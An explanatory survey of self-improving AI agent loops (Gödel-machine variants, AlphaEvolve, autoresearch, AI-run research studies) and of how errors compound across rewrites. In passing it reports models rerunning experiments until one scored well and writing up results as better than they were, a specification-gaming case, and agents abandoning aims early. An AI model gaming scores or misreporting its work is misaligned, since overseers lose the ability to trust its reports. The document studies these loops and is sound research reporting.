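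Zhang and colleagues expected better coding agents to be better at self-modification because rewriting a scaffold is a coding task. This is reasonable, but the two skills only partly overlap. In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the scaffolds while o3-mini attempted the test tasks, so a scaffold could score well because it suited o3-mini, which did none of the rewriting. Deciding what to change is also a different skill from making the change. *Hyperagents* points out that people had written the procedure that produces the editing instructions, and the agents could not alter it. They also could not alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the full system would have kept improving beyond 80 cycles.

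### Building on the best agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a simpler loop at about the same time. It keeps an archive, but the best agent so far always does the next rewrite. Half of an agent's rating depends on its benchmark score, and the other half depends equally on how little money and how little time it uses per problem. The starting agent was more elaborate than Zhang's, with several specialised sub-agents and a second model that monitored the agent for signs that it was stuck.

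Over fifteen rounds, again with no change to the models' weights, the score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 to 51 per cent. It reached 38 per cent in round four and 47 in round nine, fell to 27 in round thirteen, and peaked at 53 in the round before last. With only 50 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score by about seven points, so there may have been little real progress after round nine.

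The loop achieved much less when Robeyns and colleagues tried it on competition mathematics and advanced science questions. The model o3-mini alone scored 87 and 79 per cent on the two tests. The starting agent could pass questions to o3-mini, yet it averaged only 76 per cent, and rewriting its scaffold hardly helped. The researchers suspect that some of the added steps interrupted reasoning that the model already did well. A scaffold can help a model navigate a large codebase, but it adds little when the model can solve a problem in a single response. In such cases the frozen model limits performance, and a loop that edits only the scaffold soon reaches that limit.

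### Judging an agent by its descendants

The dips in score along the Darwin Gödel Machine's best line of descent suggest that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent together with all its descendants. Its name comes from Huxley's notion of a clade, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.

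Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its children have solved 20 of 60. Agent B has solved 9 of 20, and its children have solved 36 of 60. A's own score is higher, but its clade has solved 32 of 80 tasks, while B's has solved 45 of 80. The machine would therefore usually choose B as the next parent.

It says "usually" because the choice includes some randomness. For each agent, the machine draws a number from the distribution

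Beta(κ(1 + passes), κ(1 + failures))

where the passes and failures are totals for the whole clade, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The draws centre roughly on the clade's pass rate. They vary widely when the clade has few results and less as results accumulate, so a promising agent with little evidence behind it still gets a chance. The constant κ sets how much they vary overall.

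The machine also spreads its tests more carefully than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gives every working child the same first sixty tasks. It runs one test at a time, mostly on agents that have done well, and creates a new agent only when

(number of test results)^α ≥ number of agents

With α = ½, for example, an archive of ten agents needs 100 results before it can gain an eleventh. With a higher α, the archive would add new agents after fewer tests of the old ones.

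In Wang's model, calculating the score that made the loop fast required knowing everything in advance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine offers a practical alternative by estimating a similar score from test results. Its developers also proved a theorem linking it to Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, which has to take all later rewrites into account before it accepts one. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the theorem as saying that, under reasonable assumptions, a loop that knew the true long-run value of each clade could simulate the Gödel machine.

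In practice the loop has only an estimate, which for an agent with no children yet is just the agent's own score. A high pass rate for the clade can mean that the agent is good at improving agents, or only that it was good at the tasks to begin with. A strong agent's children inherit most of its scaffold, so they will do well even if all the edits it made to them are useless.

### Learning more from each failure

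In all these loops, an edit normally responds to one failed attempt at one task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing and testing agents but gave the agent more information before it edits itself. Sometimes the agent sees its own attempts at two different tasks, and sometimes it sees how an agent from another branch of the archive handled a task that it failed itself.

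Suppose a task requires the agent to find the right file, edit it and run the tests. A single failure may not show which step went wrong. If the agent also fails a second task that involves a difficult search but almost no editing, the search method is the most likely cause. If an agent from another branch solved the first task with the same search method, another step is probably at fault. These comparisons need no additional tests, because the archive already contains the records.

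To analyse the idea, Liu and colleagues treat a scaffold as a list of L design choices, each of them right or wrong. A task needs k particular choices to be right, so an agent with d wrong choices solves a typical task with probability

((L − d)/L)ᵏ

If an agent makes 100 choices and each task depends on three of them, an agent with 20 wrong choices solves about 51 per cent of tasks, and one with two wrong choices solves 94 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that comparing attempts makes an edit more likely to change a wrong choice, provided the comparisons are sound. In simulations with equal budgets, their method improved faster than the other two machines. But the model leaves out the hardest case from the debate over planners, a redesign that has to happen all at once, because each choice in the model can be corrected separately.

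On Polyglot, the method raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent by changing only the scaffold. That is higher than the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, which by one estimate has about 117 times as many parameters. The same scaffold also worked with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9 per cent. So a loop can bring out a great deal of unused ability in a model without changing its weights. But once an agent solves 93 per cent of a benchmark's tasks, its score has little room to rise, so the curve will flatten even if the agents keep improving.

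### Speeding up the training of the proposer

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can rewrite almost any program that a computer can score, including some of the programs that train Google's Gemini models. Gemini also writes AlphaEvolve's edits, so these edits can improve the next version of the model that proposes them.

To use AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that runs each candidate and returns one or more scores. In every cycle, AlphaEvolve takes a parent program from its archive, along with a few others for inspiration, and shows them to a Gemini model with their scores. The model writes an edit to the parent, the evaluator scores the result, and promising programs go into the archive. A fast model suggests most of the edits, and a slower, more capable one occasionally suggests better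 ones.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator can start with easy tests and run the more demanding ones only on candidates that pass. It can use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions for a typical problem. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with weaker models, used millions, and each test had to finish within twenty minutes on one processor. The better proposer therefore reduced the number of trials and made it possible to work on problems whose tests are too slow to run millions of times.

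In one early success, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of this kind, which dated from 1969. AlphaEvolve edited a program that searched for multiplication methods, rather than editing a method directly. The program started as an ordinary search using gradient descent and found the new method after 15 successive edits.

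Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Some of the improvements were very small. On one problem set by Paul Erdős, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Many of the answers that it only matched are probably the best possible. On those problems the curve flattened because no better answer exists, so a more sophisticated controller would not have improved the result.

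AlphaEvolve worked on a kernel for Gemini, a small program that carries out one demanding operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and its speed depends on how well the tiles suit the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that chooses the tiles. The evaluator timed each candidate rule on real chips, using half of a collection of typical matrix shapes, and Novikov and colleagues kept the other half for a final check. The rule affects only how the kernel divides up the work, so a bad candidate could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong.

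The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent, which implies that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Even an instant kernel would therefore have saved only about 5 per cent, just as instant sorting would barely have helped the program in the first section. Finding the rule took days of automated experiments instead of the several months engineers would have needed.

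In this case a model did help to speed up the training of its successors, but the feedback is weak. If each generation of Gemini found another 1 per cent, ten generations would cut training time by a little under 10 per cent. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each turn of this loop takes months. Even a loop that tests candidates in minutes can be slow to improve the model that proposes them, because that improvement has to wait for a new model.

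Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design the next generation of AI chips. AlphaEvolve had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a store of recently used data, where people had previously needed months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain may have been so much larger than Gemini's because Google's engineers had already worked hard on their own code. Google DeepMind gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time, so it is hard to tell whether the feedback has become stronger.

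People still choose the problems and write the evaluators, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. Some of the effort AlphaEvolve saves on finding solutions therefore goes into specifying what makes a solution valid.

### One file, one number, five minutes

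Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is a very simple loop in which a language-model agent edits a single file, a script that trains a small language model. The agent can change the network's depth, the optimiser, the learning rate or anything else in the script. It can't change the data loading or evaluation code, according to the technology blog techntrek (2026), and it can't install new software.

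Each training run stops after five minutes, which allows about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so a lower score means better predictions. If the score falls, the agent keeps its edit and builds on it. Karpathy's launch post, which Garry's List quotes, describes how the successful edits accumulate as saved versions of the script.

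Autoresearch uses the same rule for keeping changes as the (1+1) evolution strategy, which needs millions of trials on large problems. Autoresearch can manage with about a hundred trials a night because the agent's extensive existing knowledge of training neural networks gives its proposed changes a fair chance of working.

The fixed time limit makes very different designs comparable, since a larger network has to improve more per step to make up for its slower steps. It also favours changes that help within five minutes, so the loop may reject a design that would do better after a week of training. Edits that pass may also stop helping in longer runs, so someone has to test them again at full scale before using them in a large model.

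Autoresearch improves the training script. The agent is a finished model, and the small model it trains has no part in the next round of edits, so a successful night does not make the agent better at research. To close the loop, a developer would have to use the discoveries to train the agent's successor, as Google did with its kernel. People can also change the agent's written instructions. In the launch post, Karpathy suggests comparing the progress made on the same script with different instructions and different agents, which would test the agent and its instructions as well as the script.

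## How much does a more capable controller add?

Researchers can measure how much a controller contributes by running different agents on the same training script, as Karpathy suggested. They can also keep the language model the same and change the search around it, or change which parts of itself a loop may edit. By late 2026 they had done all three, usually with a fixed budget.

### The same model with a simpler search

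AlphaEvolve and its open-source relatives carefully choose which earlier programs to build on, keep archives and often mix several models. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether these features are worth having. Their simplest alternative prompts a model many times for a program that solves the problem, with no memory between requests, and keeps the best one. Another works in rounds, and before each new round it gives the model a random selection of the earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score.

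They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, a full evolutionary system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Every method used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. Repeated requests matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the method that works in rounds did so on six. They had money for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts could easily have been different. But the pattern also held in machine-learning competitions, where the method that works in rounds beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such contests, in six out of ten.

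Expert hints and a better formulation of the problem made more difference. ShinkaEvolve found its developers' published answer to a circle-packing problem in all three runs when its instructions included expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and all three methods had lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then used their understanding of the mathematics to reformulate the problem so that a program could search a larger class of functions. With the new formulation, every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

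The simple methods did fall well short on one problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in eleven dimensions. They found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so it is unclear whether its search rule explains the better result.

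*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) used the same rule as autoresearch, always building on the best program so far, but with up to 512 candidate edits per round. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so as to maximise the sum of their radii. A fairly small open model reached 2.635983, compared with AlphaEvolve's earlier 2.635863. This took 14 rounds, or about 7,000 candidates, and under five hours on eight chips. AlphaEvolve did better on a problem about sums and differences of sets, scoring 1.158 against 1.110.

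Beck and colleagues also tried evolution strategies that change the model's weights, and allowed every method the same number of model outputs. The weight updates raised the average score but not the best score, which is the only one that matters in a search for a record. Asking the unchanged model repeatedly worked better, and building on the best program worked better still on two of the three problems.

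This seems to conflict with the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, in which always building on the best agent lowered the final score by about ten points. The results probably differ because a packing program has only one task and an exact score, while a coding agent has a noisy score and must also write its successor.

### Language models against classical search

Classical search methods, which use no prior knowledge of neural networks, can tune a neural network better than a language model can. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) extracted 14 adjustable settings from the autoresearch script, such as the network's depth and several learning rates. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one chip and ran it three times. Most methods could change only the 14 settings, but some language-model agents could edit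 any of the script's code.

Two classical methods, TPE and CMA-ES, did especially well. TPE keeps a statistical record of which settings have scored well or badly. CMA-ES is an evolution strategy that uses its past successes to adjust the size of its random steps and to learn which settings to change together.

| Method | May change | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original script | nothing | 0.991 |
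| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | any code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

The gaps near the bottom of the table are small compared with the variation between runs. The three CMA-ES runs, for example, ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829. But the Qwen model clearly did badly when it could change only the settings, staying close to the original values and finishing behind random choice. Two other methods based on the same model strayed too far from them. About half their trials ran out of memory, nearly as many as with random choice, even though they were given the results of every earlier trial. CMA-ES and TPE soon learned which settings to avoid.

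The best results came from combining CMA-ES, which kept track of the search, with a language model, which had some knowledge of how networks train and could replace CMA-ES's suggestion in 30 per cent of trials. A model with only 0.8 billion parameters was enough to bring the average to 0.9766.

Ferreira and colleagues helped the classical methods considerably by choosing a sensible range for each setting. But they did not count the time the language models spent producing suggestions, which favours the models. Each method had time for about 300 trials or more, enough for CMA-ES to learn a lot.

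Existing knowledge matters more when fewer trials are allowed. *VEHBench* (2026) describes a benchmark for designing devices that turn vibration into electricity, with at most six tests per design task. CMA-ES met the requirements in 27 per cent of tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 96 per cent and used fewer than three tests on average. With 40 tests per task, on a smaller set of tasks, CMA-ES reached 58 per cent. But much of the useful knowledge was simple enough to write down as a fixed rule of thumb, which met the requirements every time without any tests. Its designs produced nearly four-fifths as much power as Gemini's.

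*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) reports something similar for models that make predictions from tabular data. Most of the language model's apparent advantage in finding good settings quickly came from the good defaults it started with. Its own suggestions added at most 0.4 percentage points. Classical search from the same defaults caught up within a few trials and then overtook it.

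Classical search needs someone to list the options first, which is hard when the best change may be a different algorithm. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) had a language model rewrite programs for least squares, the standard way of fitting a formula to data. Each search produced 200 candidate programs, cost about $10 and typically took three hours. On large problems built from particle-physics data, the resulting programs ran twice as fast as optimised existing ones. Pirazzini and Lange estimate that a program must be used between 500 and 70,000 times to recover the time spent searching, so this kind of search is worthwhile only for programs that people use often.

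### Letting the loop edit its improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to change next. *Hyperagents* tests a version that can rewrite this procedure as well. The language models stay frozen, and the starting agent is deliberately simple. Each set-up had five runs of 100 rounds, on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, which are scoring rules that a simulated four-legged robot learns from.

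The median test score on paper review rose from 0 to 0.71 when the loop could edit its improver, but stayed at 0 when the original improver made every edit. On the robot task, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37 with an editable improver and to 0.21 with a fixed one.

The scores of zero make the difference look larger than it is. The starting agent scored 0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, and guessing at random in the right format would score about 0.5. Much of the gain therefore came from learning to submit answers in the right format, though the fixed improver usually failed to fix even that. When the researchers rewrote the original machine's procedure by hand for the two tasks, the machine scored 0.59 and 0.35, not significantly worse than the editable version. Making the procedure editable brought no gain on coding, the task it was originally designed for.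 The loop's ability to edit its improver mostly replaced the work of adapting the improver to new tasks by hand.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the improvers themselves got better. The researchers froze improvers that had evolved on the first two tasks and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver's best agents had a median score of 0, and the evolved improvers' agents scored 0.63. Part of this gain again came from the answer format. But the evolved improver accounted for nearly all of it, since transferring only the evolved task agent and keeping the original improver gave 0.10. The evolved improvers had added records of which changes had worked and notes for later rounds, which are useful for almost any task.

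The advantage shrank when both loops could keep editing themselves. After 200 rounds on mathematics grading, loops that began with an evolved improver reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The evolved improver seems to have given the loop a head start without raising the level it eventually reached. People kept control of the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

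### Judging code without running the tests

A planner that understood its own design could recognise a good change before testing it. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a loop that does something close to this. In each round, a language model reads an agent's code and suggests several improvements. The loop makes each one in a separate copy of the agent. The model then compares the copies, works out which changes would help or obstruct one another, and writes one new agent that combines the compatible ones. The loop checks only that these agents run and that their basic functions work, and never measures how well they do on coding tasks.

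On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, ELITE raised the starting agent's score from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 per cent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3 per cent. ELITE took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine and a third as long as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Its controller was therefore good enough to replace most of the testing, but the agents it produced were no better.

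That result bears on Yudkowsky's argument about changes that have to be made together. ELITE can combine several changes in one step, as he expected a planner to do. On this benchmark, loops that made one change at a time reached about the same results, so combining changes saved time but did not lead to designs that the simpler loops missed. Basic checks were still essential, since performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues stopped the loop from discarding copies that did not work properly.

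A controller can also make better use of tests that the loop has already run. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that the agents in one run had together solved nine more of 60 tasks than the best single agent, so the loop was finding useful abilities but not combining them. They added a step that compares how all the earlier agents handled a task before the loop edits one of them. With the same models and number of rounds, the final score was 3.2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 5.9 points higher on Polyglot than in a loop that shared records only among the chosen parents. Even with the extra analysis, the whole process used 36 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) on SWE-bench Verified and 59 per cent fewer on Polyglot.

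### A better model in the same loop

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes training a model to be the proposer in an evolutionary loop. The 35-billion-parameter model learned to write a first program, improve it, debug it and combine two programs into one. Its developers assembled 5,758 machine-learning tasks and trained the model on them, favouring programs that scored well when run. They then ran the original and trained models in the same loop on past machine-learning competitions, with 12 hours per task on one consumer graphics card. The original model earned medals in 39 per cent of attempts and the trained one in 61 per cent.

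The developers also varied the loop and the model separately on another benchmark, NatureBench Lite. With the model fixed, their search procedure raised the share of tasks on which the system matched the best known result from 20 to 50 per cent. Switching to the trained model while keeping that search procedure raised the share to 70 per cent. The search procedure mattered much more here than in Gideoni's experiments. One possible reason is that training a machine-learning model can take minutes or hours, so wasted trials slow the loop a lot. The study covers only one upgrade of the proposer and does not show whether the trained model could help to produce an even better one.

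The largest measured effect of changing the model was on an Anthropic task in which the model speeds up a training script. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in eleven months.

In a similar test, Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI systems, had many models try to improve an optimiser without internet access. The better models chose better experiments, ran them more carefully and interpreted noisy results better, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes another such test, a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their speedup from shortening the training schedule. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable also made its own changes to the best existing solution.

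When a program can be scored quickly and exactly, replacing the model can make a much larger difference than replacing the search rule. This comparison is rough because no experiment has varied both over the same range on the same tasks.

### When there is less to guide the search

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents powered by Claude worked on a research problem and designed all the experiments themselves. The question was how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Progress on it has a natural measure:

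share of gap closed = (result − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 per cent and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

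The agents had far more time than two people, who would work about 80 hours between them in a normal week. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents still had a defined score to improve. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which suggests the agents' methods may have suited the small experiment better than the general problem. Even so, $18,000 is not much for a research project, and the agents made most of the decisions a junior researcher would make.

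Anthropic also tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments from its own researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

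The 64 per cent figure does not mean that the model had better judgement than the researchers, because every case was one where the researcher had gone wrong. The researchers would presumably have done much better on a random selection of their decisions. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because the cases stayed the same. With 129 cases, chance typically moves each figure by about four points, so the improvement is probably real, provided the judge did not favour suggestions from newer models.

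Inventing a new training method is a harder test, because the agent has to find a promising idea before it has anything to refine. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes giving two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new method. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

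GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjustment for how much its changes slowed training, and seems to have relied on older methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were, so a person would have had to check everything.

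Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, did better but still fell short of the paper's results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reproducing the human method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to reproduce it but stopped after several failed experiments. Even with the right idea, then, the models had trouble making it work.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research with no score to optimise. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' two papers as if for a conference, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

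The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the ones the human authors had pursued. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and treated them as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They spent less than half of their model budget and stopped with hours to spare, although their own AI reviewers had never recommended acceptance. The reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, although they needed to run better experiments.

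Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the work. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Agents that choose their own questions seem to have a similar weakness. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that repeatedly went from a broad research area to a finished paper without human research input. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard, but gave them low scores for novelty and generality.

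### Does fast progress need research taste?

Anthropic accepts that people still have better research taste, meaning they are better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends, but it doubts that AI progress depends on this as much as researchers think. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude can increasingly do this work for them. Anthropic expects "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good taste, because each researcher will be able to direct much more work. It also suspects that models will eventually learn taste, as they have learned other abilities.

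The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects people's judgement to hold progress back for longer. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that agents are good at improving one number at a time, whereas the best researchers get many ideas to work together and improve many things at once. In his experience, over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. One researcher can make good use of three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas. He therefore expects the final limits to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time that experiments take.

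Lambert supports his point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about tasks that only partly speed up. If a fraction h of the work still needs a person and AI makes the rest instant, the whole job can go at most

1/h times as fast

If people spend 5 per cent of their working time choosing directions, for example, AI could make research up to 20 times as fast without having any research taste. Beyond that, research would speed up only if the human share of the work kept shrinking. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good case for a large speedup, but a weaker one for a speedup that keeps compounding while people make all the important choices.

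More experiments can also make up for poor research taste. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an agent's does. The agent then needs ten times as many experiments to get the same number of successes. This hardly matters for a script that trains for five minutes, but it matters a great deal if each idea needs a training run that costs millions of dollars, unless small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones.

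This substitution works only if the loop can tell which experiments have succeeded. Autoresearch gets a score after every run. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves whether they had answered the question, and they were bad at it. They stopped while they still had money and time for more experiments.

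## Do errors build up until the loop breaks?

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will almost never get through a thousand steps without a mistake. If language models run a self-improvement loop for thousands of rounds, their mistakes could accumulate until the system stops working. Most loops guard against this by testing each change and restoring an earlier version when a change does harm. How well that works depends on how often the test is wrong and whether an earlier version can be restored.

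### Long chains of steps

If each step goes wrong with probability e, and errors are independent, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, about one attempt in 23,000 gets through a thousand steps without a mistake. The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes this argument against language models, which write their answers one token at a time. His slides, quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, give a formula for the probability that an answer of length n is correct.

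In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but points out that the argument assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no repair of mistakes. Repair makes a large difference. Suppose an agent that is on course has a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each step, and an agent that is off course has a 20 per cent chance of getting back. In the long run, the agent is on course 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, of the time.

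Real errors can also be worse than the formula assumes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task needed no planning. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Error rates rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so one mistake made the next more likely.

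Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. The best of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn before its chance of having made no mistakes fell to half. At a constant error rate, that would mean about one mistake in 3,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues also point out that, under the formula, small gains in reliability let a model complete many more steps. The chance of making no mistakes falls to half after about 0.69 divided by the error rate, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent.

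Checking each step helps even more. If a perfect checker rejects every wrong step and the agent tries again, a thousand steps at 99 per cent accuracy take about 1,010 attempts on average. If the checker misses one error in a hundred, the agent still completes the whole chain correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if language models writing mathematical proofs "hallucinate nonsense", because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again.

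A model's own judgement is a poor substitute for such a checker. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 per cent of its own errors without outside help. The strongest model made far fewer errors but corrected only 16.7 per cent of them, perhaps because they were harder to spot. The survey reports better results when something outside the model checks its work. A self-improvement loop has such a check whenever its evaluator runs the changed system and measures the result.

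### A billion rewrites

Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, considered a more demanding case, in which an AI rewrites itself a billion times and becomes far more capable. They asked how it could still have its original goals at the end. If each rewrite carries an independent risk of fatal damage, that risk must be about one in 100 billion for the AI to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving them all.

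Ordinary testing cannot establish such a low risk, because even 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. Careful human reasoning is nowhere near that reliable either. The MIRI researchers therefore looked to formal proof, in which a computer checks every step of an argument from stated axioms. Chip makers already used it because they cannot easily repair a faulty chip after selling it. A proof checker can go through ten billion steps as reliably as ten. If the axioms are true and the checker works, every change that passes is safe in the sense proved. The remaining risk is that an axiom is false or the checker is faulty. All the changes rely on the same axioms and checker, so this risk does not grow with each rewrite.

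Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also requires a proof before each rewrite. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies a difficulty with this kind of requirement. Suppose an AI is designing a successor that will act only when it can prove an action safe. The AI cannot check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, the AI has to prove this guarantee for its own axioms. Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, rules this out. A consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. A straightforward design would therefore have to refuse to build even a successor almost identical to itself, or use weaker axioms in each generation.

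The total risk can also stay low without formal proof if the risk per change falls over time. If it starts at one in ten thousand and falls by 1 per cent with every change, the total never exceeds 1 per cent, however many changes the system makes. A system that became steadily better at checking its work might achieve this, though no experiment has shown one doing so over a long run. More importantly, the calculation counts only changes that the system cannot reverse. If a rewrite breaks the system in a test and the loop discards it, it adds nothing to the risk.

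### Seven hundred proposals

Suppose a loop tries each of 700 changes to a program once. Twenty would each raise the program's performance by 0.5 per cent, and the other 680 would each lower it by 0.5 per cent. The effects compound.

| How the loop chooses | Good changes kept | Bad changes kept | Final performance (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 20 | 680 | 3.7 |
| Perfect test | 20 | 0 | 110.5 |
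| Test wrongly keeps 1% of bad changes | 20 | 6.8 on average | 106.8 |
| Test wrongly keeps 3% of bad changes | 20 | 20.4 on average | 99.7 |

The proposer is wrong 97 per cent of the time in every row. It destroys the program without a test, but produces a gain of 10.5 per cent with a perfect one. A *false acceptance* is a bad change that the loop keeps because the test scored it as an improvement. A false acceptance rate of 3 per cent is enough to eliminate the gain.

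The break-even rate follows from setting gains equal to losses. Let G be the number of good proposals and g the gain from each, and let B be the number of bad proposals and h the harm from each. If the test keeps all the good changes and a fraction a of the bad ones, the loop breaks even, for small effects, when

a × B × h = G × g, so a = Gg/(Bh)

Here g and h are equal, so the break-even rate is 20/680, or about 2.9 per cent. If the test also rejects half the good changes, the break-even rate halves to about 1.5 per cent.

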